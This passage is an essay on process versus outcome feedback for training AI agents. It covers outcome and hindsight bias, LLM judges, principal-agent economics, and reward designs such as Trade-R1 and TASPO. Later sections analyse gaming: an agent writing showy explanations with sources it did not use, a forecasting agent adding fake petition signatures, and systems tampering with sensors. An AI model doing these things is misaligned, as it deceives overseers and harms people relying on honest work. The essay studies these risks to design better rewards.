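Scoring decision quality directly avoids both problems, but it is much harder for the judge, who has to know what the agent knew, estimate the odds and weigh the possible results. It fails when the judge shares the agent's misconceptions. Suppose an agent makes 200 bad decisions. A judge who misses one in ten at random lets 20 through, and a second, independent judge reduces that to two. But if 160 of the bad decisions come from a misconception that all the judges share, those 160 get through however many judges there are. Baron and Hershey's participants would have rated an agent highly if it thought a test was always worth ordering. Choudhury's reward models had a similar weakness, since their scores all rose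 together while the agent got worse.

### Outcome bias

Even a judge who knows the odds may be swayed by the result. Baron and Hershey tested this in five experiments, always telling people everything relevant that the decision-maker had known. In the first, they asked 20 students to rate the quality of the thinking behind 15 medical decisions, including the bypass operation with an 8% risk of death. The scale ran from 3 ("clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable") to −3. The physician's decision to operate averaged 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died.

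The table shows how much higher people rated decisions with good results than those with bad results in the first four experiments. The standardised difference is the average difference divided by its standard deviation across judges, calculated here from the published test statistics.

| What people rated | Judges | Scale | Average difference | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical decisions | 20 | −3 to 3 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
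| Physicians' decisions to operate | 39 | −30 to 30 | 4.97 | 0.50 |
| Choices between gambles | 40 | −30 to 30 | 9.91 | 0.85 |
| Physicians' decisions, judged by people who said results should not count | 29 | −30 to 30 | 2.90 | 0.39 |
| The same physicians' future competence | 25 | 0 to 100 | 3.41 | 0.45 |

The gambles are the clearest case, because nobody could suspect that the decision-maker had private information. In one, a man chose between a sure $200 and an 80% chance of $300, decided by a fair roulette wheel. When he took the gamble, his decision received an average rating of 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the sure $200, the average was 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won, so the gamble's result affected his rating even when he had turned it down.

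In the fourth experiment, hospital staff whom the physician did not choose carried out the operation, so a death was not evidence about the physician's surgical skill. The participants still predicted that physicians whose patients had died would be less competent in future. A few people, whose answers the researchers left out, openly defended this reasoning. One wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions".

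People in these four experiments saw several versions of the same case, which might have suggested to them that the result was supposed to matter. In the fifth, each of 111 students saw only one version. They imagined that another student would pick a deck of cards for both of them, and that a red card would win each of them $20. One deck was half red, and the other had an unknown mix of red and black. In one version, the other student drew from the unknown deck first, then switched to the half-red one. Switching makes sense after a black card, because it suggests that the unknown deck has few red cards, but not after a red card. A student who switched after losing the first draw had therefore made a better choice than one who switched after winning it. But when the student won both draws, 13 people became more willing to let that student choose for them again and one became less willing.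 When the student lost both, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom read one version. On the original scale from −3 to 3, the physician's decision averaged 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death, a standardised difference of 1.10. When the patient had made the decision, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90, a difference of 0.77. These effects are larger than the original ones for the same case (0.53 and 0.21), but the designs differ. Many of the 1988 participants remembered and repeated their earlier rating of a matching case, which would have hidden some of the bias. Neither study included people who heard no result, so it is unclear whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them.

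Participants in the two studies differed on whether results should count in judging a decision. Seven of the eight students Baron and Hershey asked after their first experiment said they should not. Only 44 people in the replication said the same, and the average answer there was well towards "definitely yes", so for most of them counting the result was consistent with their own standard. The 44 who said results should not count still rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96).

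### Hindsight bias

Knowing a result can change what a judge thinks the odds were. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in 1975. He described a situation to people, told some of them how it had turned out, and asked that group what probability people who did not know the result would give it. Their answers were higher than the probabilities that uninformed people actually gave.

Hindsight bias and outcome bias can occur separately. A reviewer who decides after a patient's death that the risk must have looked closer to 20% than 8% shows hindsight bias. A reviewer who accepts the 8% but still rates the decision lower because the patient died shows outcome bias. Baron and Hershey ruled out hindsight bias by stating the probabilities. Outside a laboratory, a reviewer usually has to estimate them, and both biases can then push the rating in the same direction.

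A bad result also draws attention to whatever might have prevented it. Baron and Hershey point out that critics can always say a decision-maker should have gathered more information or considered other options. The same criticism applies when a decision turns out well, but people don't think of it then. They found some evidence for this explanation in people's ratings of the arguments for and against each decision, though it accounted for only part of the bias.

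### Judging people on their process or their results

People decide differently when they expect to answer for their decisions. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews a large body of experiments on when this expectation reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. Hall (2015) cites the review as evidence that accountability can both reduce bias and increase it.

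Most early comparisons favoured holding people accountable for process. Patil and colleagues list studies in which process accountability made people less likely to keep investing in a failing project, better calibrated in their probability estimates and more thorough in their search for information. They also describe two flaws in this research. People in the process groups usually did not know what their evaluators considered a good method, so the safest course was to think carefully about everything, whereas employees usually know and can just conform. The process groups also often got a respectful interview about their reasoning, while some of the outcome groups got only a bonus for being right, so the benefit may have come partly from how the researchers treated people.

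The advantage also depends on the task. De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, found that process accountability improved simple judgments but not judgments that required considering the cues together. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, found no effect in either direction. In *Do the Right Thing*, advertising professionals acted out a meeting about an advertisement, and accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information that their judges would find acceptable over the most accurate information.

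*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022) combined nine experiments with 1,080 participants and found almost no overall difference between the two types of accountability (0.09 standard deviations in favour of outcome accountability, with a 95% interval that includes zero). Outcome accountability did better by 0.48 standard deviations on complex tasks, while process accountability did better by 0.96 on simple ones. But only three of the experiments used simple tasks, and results varied widely within both groups, so these averages are a weak guide to any particular task.

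Of the nine experiments, Chang and colleagues' tournament is the most relevant to decisions affected by chance. The researchers randomly assigned 1,850 people to three kinds of accountability and asked them up to 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. Everyone received the same training in forecasting. The outcome group was judged only on accuracy. The process group was judged on a score out of 100. Half of the score came from the four counts of activity, and half came from other trained forecasters, who rated the group's written explanations without seeing the forecasts. The researchers promised this group that bad luck on a question would not lower their scores. In the hybrid group, accuracy and process counted equally.

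The table gives the Brier score of each group's average forecast. This version of the score runs from 0 to 2, so scores on yes-or-no questions are double what they would be under the version used earlier. The last column shows how often reading a forecaster's explanation led someone else to change a forecast.

| Group | Brier score (lower is better) | Explanations that changed a reader's forecast |
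|---|---|---|
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |
| Hybrid | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Outcome | 0.277 | 8.2% |

The gap between the process and outcome groups was smaller for individual forecasters, at 0.018, and was not detectable by another measure of accuracy. Individuals in the two groups did equally well on early questions, but those in the outcome group did better on later ones.

People held accountable for their process gave more persuasive explanations, but readers who changed their forecasts improved them by about the same amount whether or not the explanation came from someone in that group. A judge who rewards persuasive reasoning may therefore get reasoning that is more persuasive but no more accurate.

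Chang and colleagues suggest that forecasters learned things from results that the guidelines had left out. Another possible reason is that the outcome group got accuracy scores about three times a month, while the process group learned how each question had turned out but got no accuracy scores until the season ended. The setting also suited learning from results because there were many questions with clear answers. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation supervised by Tetlock, reports that accountability generally did not improve performance when chance played a very large part, and sometimes made it worse.

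### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly use language models to grade the work of other models, and these judges seem to show hindsight bias too. Nakayashiki cites Almeida and colleagues (2024), who replicated a study on hindsight and legal responsibility and found much larger effects in language models than in people. He also cites Matsuura and colleagues (2026), who found that models' judgments shifted when the models were given a patient's complete medical timeline.

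Verdicts on other cases can also sway a model. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, gave models written policies and 65 requests for refunds, repairs and the like, together with three past cases and the recorded decision to approve or deny each one. The experiment does not test hindsight, because the recorded outcomes were these decisions rather than what happened afterwards. It matters for process feedback because developers may show a judge past verdicts as examples of the standard to apply.

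In one request, a guest wanted a refund because the hot water in a rented flat ran out after ten minutes. The policy covered advertised amenities that did not work but excluded minor inconveniences. Without any past cases in the record, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the refund in three of six tries. The researchers then added three near-copies of the request with weaker claims, such as a shower head that sprayed slightly to one side. The model never approved the guest's refund when the record showed these as denied, and approved it every time when the record showed them as approved.

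The next table gives the average change in approval rates, in percentage points. In the middle column, the recorded decisions change from "deny" to "approve" while the facts stay the same. In the last column, there are no recorded decisions, and past cases with strong claims replace ones with weak claims.

| Model | Effect of recorded approvals | Effect of stronger past claims |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | −23.8 |
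| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | −22.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | −19.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | −27.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8 | −12.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1 | −27.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4 | −19.0 |

For the last three models, the effect of the recorded decisions was too small to distinguish from zero. The past claims themselves affected every model, probably because having only ten minutes of hot water seems minor next to having no water at all. Removing the verdicts from a judge's examples therefore does not make the examples neutral.

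A mistaken verdict can also influence later ones. When a search tool picked the past cases from a store and the researchers reversed every stored decision, DeepSeek's approval rate moved 24.9 points towards the reversed decisions. All of these figures apply to close calls, since the researchers chose requests that DeepSeek sometimes approved and sometimes denied.

### Hiding the result, fixing the criteria and pooling decisions

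Telling a judge to ignore something may not fully remove its influence. When Yao and colleagues told DeepSeek not to rely on recorded decisions, the effect of those decisions fell only from 39 points to 29. A different instruction, which warned that past decisions might be wrong and told the model to follow the written criteria, reduced the effect to 22. Nakayashiki's note about judging a decision by what was known beforehand helped some models but not others.

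Hiding the result from the judge is more reliable. For a software agent, engineers can cut the record off at the moment of decision, which removes any error message that followed and everything the agent did in response. But they cannot remove results that a language model learned from its training data, so a model should judge only decisions about events after that data ends.

Hiding the result also removes useful evidence when the agent knew things that the judge does not. A trader's repeated successes may be the only sign of good private information. Baron and Hershey add that results are especially useful when decision-makers have a reason to deceive their evaluators about what they knew. The best arrangement gives the judge everything the agent saw and nothing that came later. This is often possible with a software agent, because its input is on record.

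If the reviewer already knows the result, considering the decision-maker's reasons can help. Aiyer and colleagues cite research by Sezer and colleagues (2016), in which drawing people's attention to a decision-maker's intentions before they gave a rating reduced outcome bias. The Colorado Division of Probation Services' *Trust the process not the product* (2019) advises reviewers to consider what was known at the time before they give feedback. It also suggests asking staff how they would decide in different scenarios, in case they are using a rule only because it happened to work before. Engineers can test the two-tool agent in a similar way by swapping the success rates in the log. An agent that chooses for the right reason will switch tools. Luck doesn't affect this test because it doesn't require calling either tool.

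Writing the criteria down beforehand prevents a judge from inventing a requirement after a failure, such as one more test that the doctor should have ordered. But Yao and colleagues' models were given written criteria and were still swayed by the outcome, because the criteria leave room for interpretation in close calls. Tighter criteria leave less room, but they also make it easier to satisfy the criteria without deciding carefully.

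Judges can also pool the results of many similar decisions. A judge can learn almost nothing about a hospital from one death among patients like the man with the heart condition. In a hundred such operations, eight deaths are expected, with a standard deviation of 2.7, so 16 would be a good reason to investigate. The comparison is fair only if the patients were equally ill. Pooling does not remove a judge's consistent errors, such as always overrating useless tests.

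### Where the standard comes from

A defender of outcome feedback can object that process feedback also depends on results. A reviewer who calls the bypass operation reasonable relies on the 8% death rate, which comes from counting deaths. The judge of the two-tool agent relies on a log of earlier successes and failures. Chang and colleagues chose the four counts in their process score by analysing three previous years of the tournament to find behaviour that correlated with accuracy. If all standards come from results in this way, process feedback only moves the dependence on outcomes from the learner to the judge.

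Part of the standard does not come from results. Whether relief from pain is worth an 8% risk of death depends on what the patient values, and Baron and Hershey note that we can't learn those values from a result. We also don't need a record of failed X-rays to see that a test is pointless if no finding would change the treatment. But the probabilities in such an argument mostly come from past cases, so the objection is largely right about them.

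It is useful for the judge, rather than the learner, to learn from outcomes, because the judge can draw on far more cases. A surgeon who estimated the risk of the bypass operation from 40 patients would have a standard error of 4.3 percentage points, compared with 0.3 points from a register of 10,000 operations. The judge can also use the register to assess any surgeon's decision before the next operation takes place, so surgeons don't each have to learn the risk from their own patients' deaths.

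How much this helps depends on how accurate the judge is. If a judge's estimate of a success rate p is wrong by an amount b, the average of n independent results is about as accurate when

n = p(1 − p) / b²

For the better tool, with p = 0.85, a judge who is wrong by 10 percentage points is as good as 13 results, and one who is wrong by 5 points is as good as 51. A judge therefore helps most when results are slow, expensive or rare. An agent that gets thousands of quick results will soon know more than a mediocre judge. The outcome group's growing lead in the tournament fits this pattern.

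One way to test the judge is to check whether the decisions it approves turn out better than those it rejects. If the success rates are 85% and 60%, this takes the results of about 47 approved and 47 rejected decisions, as many as comparing the options directly. But one test can support many later judgments, as long as the decisions stay similar.

Even a well-tested standard can fail once people are rewarded for meeting it. In all three of Chang and colleagues' groups, forecasters who reported using the guidelines more were more accurate, but the group rewarded for good process was the least accurate. Careful forecasters may both follow guidelines and forecast well, in which case rewarding people for following guidelines makes them do so more often without making them more careful. A judge therefore needs testing again after training, on decisions by agents that have learned what it rewards.

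Sometimes a judge has no record of similar cases to pool, because the tool is new, the product is unlike any earlier one, or the results will take decades. The judge can use a broader class of cases, such as other new tools from the same supplier, but reasonable judges may disagree about which class is relevant. An old record can be just as unhelpful if conditions have changed, since a log from before a software update may cover tools that now behave differently. In these cases a judge can still catch errors of logic and ignored evidence. Beyond that, the judge is comparing one estimate of the odds with the agent's, and only results can show which was closer.

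## Combining a noisy result with a judgment of the work

A reward can include both a judge's rating of a decision and the decision's result. The judge gives the rating before the result is known, and the result can then correct it. How much each should count depends on how large its errors are and whether the agent can learn to exploit them.

### Weighting by accuracy

Let e be the agent's effort, including how well it chose its means. Suppose the result is x = e + ε, where ε is luck with a standard deviation of 3. A judge who has not seen the result gives a rating y = e + δ, where the error δ has a standard deviation of 1. Both errors average zero and are independent. If the result gets weight w and the rating gets 1 − w, the variance of the error in the combined estimate is

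9w² + (1 − w)²

This is lowest when each signal's weight is proportional to one over its variance:

w = (1/9) / (1/9 + 1/1) = 0.1

| Weight on the result | Standard deviation of the error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 3.00 |

The result should get some weight, but adding it to the rating reduces the error by only 5%, and weighting the two equally is worse than ignoring the result. Suppose a careful agent gets a rating of +1 and an unlucky result of −3, while a careless agent gets a rating of −1 and a lucky result of +3. The best estimates of their effort are +0.6 and −0.6, so each estimate has the same sign as the judge's rating. The average of nine independent results would get as much weight as the rating.

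These weights assume that the judge has not seen the result. If outcome bias has already made the result 20% of the rating, that is twice the weight it should have. The best estimate corrects for this by subtracting 0.125 times the result from 1.125 times the rating.

### The informativeness principle

Economists have studied the same problem in setting pay. An employer cannot see how hard an employee works, only an outcome that luck also affects. A fixed wage gives the employee no financial reason to work harder. Tying pay to the outcome provides one, but it also makes the employee's income depend on luck, and people who dislike risk want extra pay for bearing it.

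Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, asked when an employer should base pay on a further signal, such as a supervisor's report. His answer, the informativeness principle, is that a signal is valuable if and only if it adds information about what the employee did beyond what the outcome already provides. A signal y is worthless when the joint probability of x and y factors as

f(x, y | e) = g(x | e) × h(y | x)

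because, once x is known, the distribution of y no longer depends on effort. A very noisy signal still passes this test, so even casual supervision has some value. The principle ignores the cost of collecting the signal, which can easily exceed a small benefit.

Signals about luck can be useful too. One of Holmström's examples is a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine runs. Better maintenance makes it run longer on average, but a part outside his control can also fail. If an inspection can show which part failed, he should get more pay for the same running time when that part was outside his control.

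Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), gives the example of a householder whose precautions affect whether a burglary happens but not how much the burglar takes. The householder should pay a fixed amount after any burglary and the insurer should pay the rest, because the size of the loss adds no information about the precautions.

The lecture also explains why the best pay scheme resembles statistical inference. If an employee can choose high or low effort, the best pay s(x) satisfies

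1/u′(s(x)) = λ + μ[1 − f_L(x)/f_H(x)]

where u′ is the value to the employee of a little more pay, f_L and f_H are the probabilities of the outcome under low and high effort, and λ and μ are positive constants. Pay is higher when the outcome is stronger evidence of high effort, which is not always when the outcome is better. A mediocre profit in a boom can be evidence of slacking, while a smaller profit in a slump can be evidence of hard work.

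With normally distributed errors, the weighted average 0.1x + 0.9y contains all the information about effort in the two signals, so pay needs to depend only on that average. In Holmström's linear model, the best share of the measured value to pay out is

α = 1 / (1 + rσ²c″)

where r is the employee's aversion to risk, σ² is the variance of the measure and c″ is how fast the marginal cost of effort rises. With r and c″ both equal to 1, the share is 10% for the result alone, 50% for the rating alone and 53% for the weighted average.

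Actual contracts often depart from the principle. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* notes that companies often do not adjust chief executives' bonuses for their industry's performance, so oil executives can benefit when the oil price rises. Holmström accepts that such adjustments often make sense, but he warns against removing the oil price's effect entirely, because executives should consider the price when they invest.

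One obstacle to applying the principle to machine learning is that a learner that maximises expected reward is indifferent to risk, and Harris and Raviv (1979) found that monitoring brings no gain when the agent is indifferent to risk. Reducing noise still helps such a learner, because it then needs fewer runs. In the example, using the weighted average instead of the result alone cuts the variance from 9 to 0.9, so the learner needs about a tenth as many runs to detect the same difference in effort.

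### A judge the agent can fool

The weight of 0.9 also depends on the agent being unable to influence the judge's error. Suppose the agent can raise its rating by real effort e or by show m, such as citing sources it did not use. Real effort costs e²/2 and show costs km²/2. If each point of rating earns b, the agent produces b/k of show, which wastes b²/(2k). Random error in the rating costs rb²σ²/2. Both costs grow with b², so manipulation has the same effect on the best weight as adding 1/(rk) to the rating's variance.

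With r = 1 and k = 1/8, the rating's effective variance rises from 1 to 9. The rating and the result should then get equal weight, although the rating is still three times as precise when the agent does nothing for show. Holmström and Milgrom (1991) make the same general point in a footnote to *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, that manipulation can weaken the best incentives just as measurement error does. For a learner, manipulation is worse than noise because it does not average out over many runs.

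### Effort moves to whatever is measured

Holmström and Milgrom's paper is mainly about jobs with several tasks. Their leading example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Teachers would probably work harder on the basic skills in the test, but they might spend less time teaching curiosity, creative thinking and clear expression, which the test does not measure.

Suppose the test measures basic skills perfectly and nobody can measure the other skills at all. Let B₁ and B₂ be the value of one more unit of effort on each, and let d be how much effort on the other skills falls when effort on basic skills rises by one unit. As long as teachers put some effort into both, the best reward for basic skills is

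B₁ − B₂d

If the two kinds of effort are equally valuable and d is 0.5, the best reward for test scores is half of what basic skills are worth. If d is 1 instead, the best reward is zero, so the school should ignore the test even though it accurately measures something the school values. If the other skills are three times as valuable and d is 0.5, the school would do best to penalise high scores.

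This depends on teachers putting some effort into the other skills without a reward for it, as Holmström and Milgrom think people do when they enjoy part of their work. A language model has no comparable enjoyment, but it keeps habits from earlier training, which a strong reward for something else can gradually weaken.

Holmström's lecture describes how the American bank Wells Fargo rewarded branch managers for selling extra products to existing customers and kept raising the targets. Some managers began opening accounts without the customers' knowledge. These accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties.

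An agent rewarded for both results and reasoning has a similar choice between making better decisions and writing explanations that score well. Employers can reduce the problem by weakening the reward for whatever is easy to measure, or by giving the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. Engineers can also try to design an explanation score that is hard to raise without making better decisions.

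### Trade-R1: multiplying profit by reasoning

Trade-R1, the stock-picking system of Sun and colleagues, combines the two signals in one reward. Each day, a model with 8 billion parameters receives about 30,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of news, prices and commentary, and one of 15 investment styles to follow. It writes out its reasoning and chooses stocks. The result r is the stocks' ten-day return above the market index, minus trading costs.

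To judge the reasoning, software first finds the passages that mention the chosen stocks and keeps the most relevant. A second language model then gives three scores between 0 and 1:

- **Factuality:** whether the evidence supports the reasoning.
- **Deduction:** whether the decision follows from the reasoning.
- **Consistency:** whether the decision fits the evidence.

The reasoning score s is their average. Sun and colleagues tried two ways of adding it to the reward. The additive reward is

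G = r + 2s

and the multiplicative reward is

G = r(0.5 + s) if r > 0, and r(2 − s) if r ≤ 0

The table shows both for gains and losses of 10%, with s = 1 for sound reasoning and s = 0 for poor reasoning. In the table, r is in percentage points. The paper does not state a unit for r, but says that the 2 is meant to balance the sizes of the two terms.

| Trade | Additive reward | Multiplicative reward |
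|---|---|---|
| Gain of 10%, sound reasoning | 12 | 15 |
| Gain of 10%, poor reasoning | 10 | 5 |
| Loss of 10%, sound reasoning | −8 | −10 |
| Loss of 10%, poor reasoning | −10 | −20 |

Under the additive reward, sound reasoning is always worth 2 points. Under the multiplicative reward, it is worth 10 points when the stocks move by 10% and almost nothing when they barely move, so chance also affects how much the reasoning counts.

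The multiplicative formula treats losses differently because a plain product, r × s, would reward bad reasoning on losing trades. A 10% loss would score −10 with sound reasoning and 0 with poor reasoning. When Sun and colleagues trained a model on the plain product, its reasoning score averaged 0.711 on profitable trades and 0.578 on losing ones. Although a trade's outcome isn't known in advance, a model can learn to reason badly about the kinds of trade that often lose money. With the multiplicative formula, the average reasoning score on losing trades was 0.966.

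### What the trading results support

Sun and colleagues trained the models on Chinese shares from July 2024 to June 2025, then tested them on Chinese and American shares from July to October 2025. The table gives averages over five training runs. The hallucination rate measures how much the models made things up.

| Model | Return, China | Reasoning score, China | Hallucination rate, China | Return, US | Reasoning score, US | Hallucination rate, US |
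|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.6% | 0.897 | 1.9% | 16.9% | 0.774 | 6.9% |
| Trained on returns only | 37.6% | 0.437 | 22.5% | 12.6% | 0.659 | 14.1% |
| Additive reward | 39.4% | 0.956 | 0.4% | 11.4% | 0.758 | 9.2% |
| Multiplicative reward | 37.8% | 0.974 | 0.1% | 15.3% | 0.777 | 8.0% |
| Market index | 17.9% | – | – | 10.4% | – | – |

The Chinese results are good evidence that rewarding only returns can ruin the reasoning without hurting returns. Adding the reasoning score to the reward prevented this with no visible downside. But the same judge scored the reasoning in both training and testing, so part of the improvement may come from the model learning what that judge scores highly. Sun and colleagues stopped training at a preset point and leave open whether a longer run would teach the model to get high scores without reasoning well.

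On American shares, most of the benefit disappeared. The multiplicative reward produced better reasoning than training on returns alone, but hardly better than no training, and slightly more hallucination. The untrained model had the highest average return of the four. The multiplicative reward's return was 2.7 percentage points higher than that of returns-only training, but the standard error was about 2 points, so the lead is uncertain.

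The standard error covers only the randomness of training. All the models faced the same market luck over four months, a span that contains only about eight separate ten-day holding periods. Both markets rose, so taking extra risk would have tended to increase returns.

The multiplicative reward weakens what the model learns from lucky trades but does not stop that learning, as Sun and colleagues argue it does. A lucky, badly reasoned gain of 10% still earns 5 points, half its original value. A soundly reasoned trade would have to gain at least 3.3% to earn as much, and one that lost 10% through bad luck would score 15 points less than the lucky trade. The weighted average in the earlier example would rank the careful, unlucky agent first.

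The multiplicative reward also favours volatile stocks. With the trained model's average reasoning score of 0.974, a 10% gain earns 14.7 points and a 10% loss loses 10.3. A stock equally likely to rise or fall by 10% therefore earns 2.2 points on average, although its expected return is zero. The test does not show whether this mattered, since the largest fall from a peak was about 12% in China under both combined rewards.

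The three scores also measure consistency, which is only part of decision quality. A model can correctly report that a company beat its profit forecast, conclude that the shares are worth buying, and buy them. All three scores could be high even if the price already reflected the news.

Accurate judging still seems to matter a lot. When the judge had to read the whole 30,000-token input instead of selected passages, the Chinese return under the multiplicative reward fell from 37.8% to 26.5%, below the untrained model's return.

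The similarly named *Trading-R1* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2025), from a different team, uses the two kinds of feedback at different stages of training. It first rewards the model for organising an investment report properly, then for backing each claim with a quotation and a source. In the last stage, the reward depends on market results, adjusted for each stock's volatility. The team trained the model on 14 large companies over 18 months and reports better risk-adjusted returns than other language models on six stocks and funds. Teaching sound reasoning first gives the last stage better decisions to reinforce, but rewarding results could still erode that reasoning.

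### Step rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Adding a reasoning bonus to the result can change which policy is best. Under Trade-R1's additive reward, a model should give up as much as 2 percentage points of return to raise its reasoning score from 0 to 1. That trade may be worthwhile if people will rely on the reasoning. If reasoning matters only as a way to get better results, engineers need a step reward that guides the learner without changing which policy is best.

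Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found such a reward, known as potential-based shaping. Engineers give every situation s a score Φ(s), the potential, for how promising it looks. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount on future rewards, equal to 1 if they count in full. The agent gains when its situation improves and pays the gain back when it gets worse.

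In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes a bicycle that must reach a goal worth 100 points and loses 1 point with each move. If engineers add 3 points for every move towards the goal, going forward and back again earns (−1 + 3) − 1 = +1, so the rider can earn more by circling forever. In an experiment with a similar bonus, a simulated bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. If the bonus is instead the change in a potential that rises from 0 to 3, 6 and 9 along the route, moving back loses an extra 3 points and each loop loses 2 overall.

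The proof rests on one equation:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

where Q is the expected result of each action under the best policy and Q′ is the same quantity with the extra reward. Every action in a situation loses the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. This holds however chance affects the next situation, and even if the potentials are wrong. According to *Calculus on MDPs* (2022), no other kind of added reward keeps the best policies unchanged in every environment.

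If future rewards count in full, the potential must have the same value at every ending. Otherwise, an agent could keep a bonus for finishing with an impressive but wrong answer. This requirement makes the extra rewards add up to the same total for every rollout of a task, so they have no effect on group-relative training that uses only each rollout's total. They help only learners that use the reward at each step.

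Wiewiora (2003) proved that, for several learning algorithms, this kind of shaping has the same effect as using the potentials as the learner's initial value estimates. The judge's opinion then works like an initial guess that later results can correct. Learning is faster if the guess is good and slower if it is bad.

Reward shaping does not remove luck from the reward. If the potential is the true expected return V(s), the shaped reward without discounting is r + V(s′) − V(s), which is the quantity that Pan and Schölkopf split into skill and luck. An agent whose tool crashes still loses reward, but immediately instead of at the end.

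### Letting the judge divide the credit

Yang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization*, give the judge a narrower role. In TASPO, the method they released in August 2026, the result determines whether a rollout earns credit or blame, and process scores determine how much of it each action gets. The advantage of the action at step t is

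Ã_t = A × w_t

where A is the whole rollout's advantage from ordinary GRPO. The weights w_t must average 1 and stay between 1 − c and 1 + c, where c is less than 1. For example, a failed rollout with an advantage of −1 and four actions might have weights of 0.8, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.2. Every action still gets some blame, but the two better ones get less.

The weights come from other attempts at the same task. A separate language model reads the successful rollouts, extracts advice such as "open the cabinet before looking inside", and checks which advice applies to the rollout it is scoring. The policy then calculates how probable each of its actions would have been with and without the advice. Actions that the advice makes more probable get more credit in a successful rollout and less blame in a failed one.

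TASPO beat ordinary GRPO by an average of 10.6 points across three sets of tasks and three models. It did not beat every rival. With the 7-billion-parameter model, a method called OPID matched it on ALFWorld, the household text game, and did better on an online shopping task. A further comparison on ALFWorld tested different ways of using process feedback:

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Process feedback alone | 28.1% |
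| Results alone (GRPO) | 75.0% |
| Results plus a separate process objective | 81.7% |
| TASPO | 87.9% |

Process feedback alone did badly here because it trained the model to imitate what it would have done with the advice, whether or not that led to success. Adding this imitation objective to the reward for results helped, but using the advice only to divide the credit helped more.

TASPO protects training from a bad judge better than from chance results. Because the weights are always positive, every action gets credit after a lucky success and blame after an unlucky failure. The one-call version of the two-tool example has only one action, so its weight must be 1 and TASPO is identical to GRPO. TASPO also learns its advice from successful rollouts, some of which may have succeeded by luck. If the worse tool happened to work and the better one failed, the advice could recommend the worse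 tool.

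## What rewarding effort does to an agent's incentives

A combined reward treats the result and the judge's rating as two measurements of the same decision, but they give the agent different incentives. An agent learns to raise whatever its reward depends on. If that includes the result, the agent is rewarded for any means of securing it, including means the designers did not want. Nothing that happens after an action can raise a reward that depends only on how the action looked beforehand.

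### A forecaster that can influence the event

The forecasting models described earlier could not affect the events they predicted. Suppose an agent with internet access has to forecast whether a petition will reach 10,000 signatures by Friday. As before, if the forecast is p and the true probability is q, the expected Brier penalty is (p − q)² for the forecaster's error plus q(1 − q) for luck. This agent can change q by adding fake signatures. At q = 0.5, even an accurate forecast has an expected penalty of 0.25. If fake signatures raise q to 0.9, the expected penalty for an accurate forecast falls to 0.09. Training on results would reinforce the fraud, and the agent's forecasts would look unusually good.

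A judge who scores a forecast by comparing it with the evidence available at the time leaves luck out of the score. Signatures that the agent adds later can't change that score.

This protection has a gap if the agent makes a new forecast every day. Reinforcement learning normally credits an action with all the rewards that follow it. Fake signatures today could make tomorrow's question easier, and the judge's approval of tomorrow's forecast would then reinforce them. The agent's incentives therefore depend both on what the reward measures and on how far back training carries it:

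| | Training credits an action with later rewards too | Training credits an action with its own reward only |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for results | The agent gains from any route to a good result, however long | The agent gains only from immediate results |
| Reward for how the action looks beforehand | The agent gains from making its later actions easier to approve | The agent gains only from approval of this action |

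### The argument of Stuhlmüller and Byun

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun made the best-known case for process feedback in 2022, in the essay by Ought that describes the two kinds of feedback as ends of a spectrum. They argue that process feedback works where results are unavailable:

1. Some of the most valuable tasks produce no results in time to learn from, such as forecasting the effects of a policy over 30 years. Results are plentiful for tasks like keeping people watching videos, so training on results improves those abilities faster.
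2. People can trust work without having seen how similar work turned out. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it.
3. Designers can break many long tasks into short pieces that make sense on their own, and people can demonstrate or judge each piece.
4. Process feedback can therefore train systems for long tasks whose results nobody has seen.

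They also argue that process feedback avoids the gaming of outcome measures:

1. Nobody can write down everything that makes a result good, so any outcome measure fails to separate some results that are good from others that only look good.
2. As systems become more capable, they get better at finding the easiest way to score well. If tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions is easier than doing good work, a system will eventually do that.
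3. If people understand the role of each part of a system and approve each part because it performs that role well, no part needs to pursue the overall measure.
4. Such a system may therefore avoid this kind of failure.

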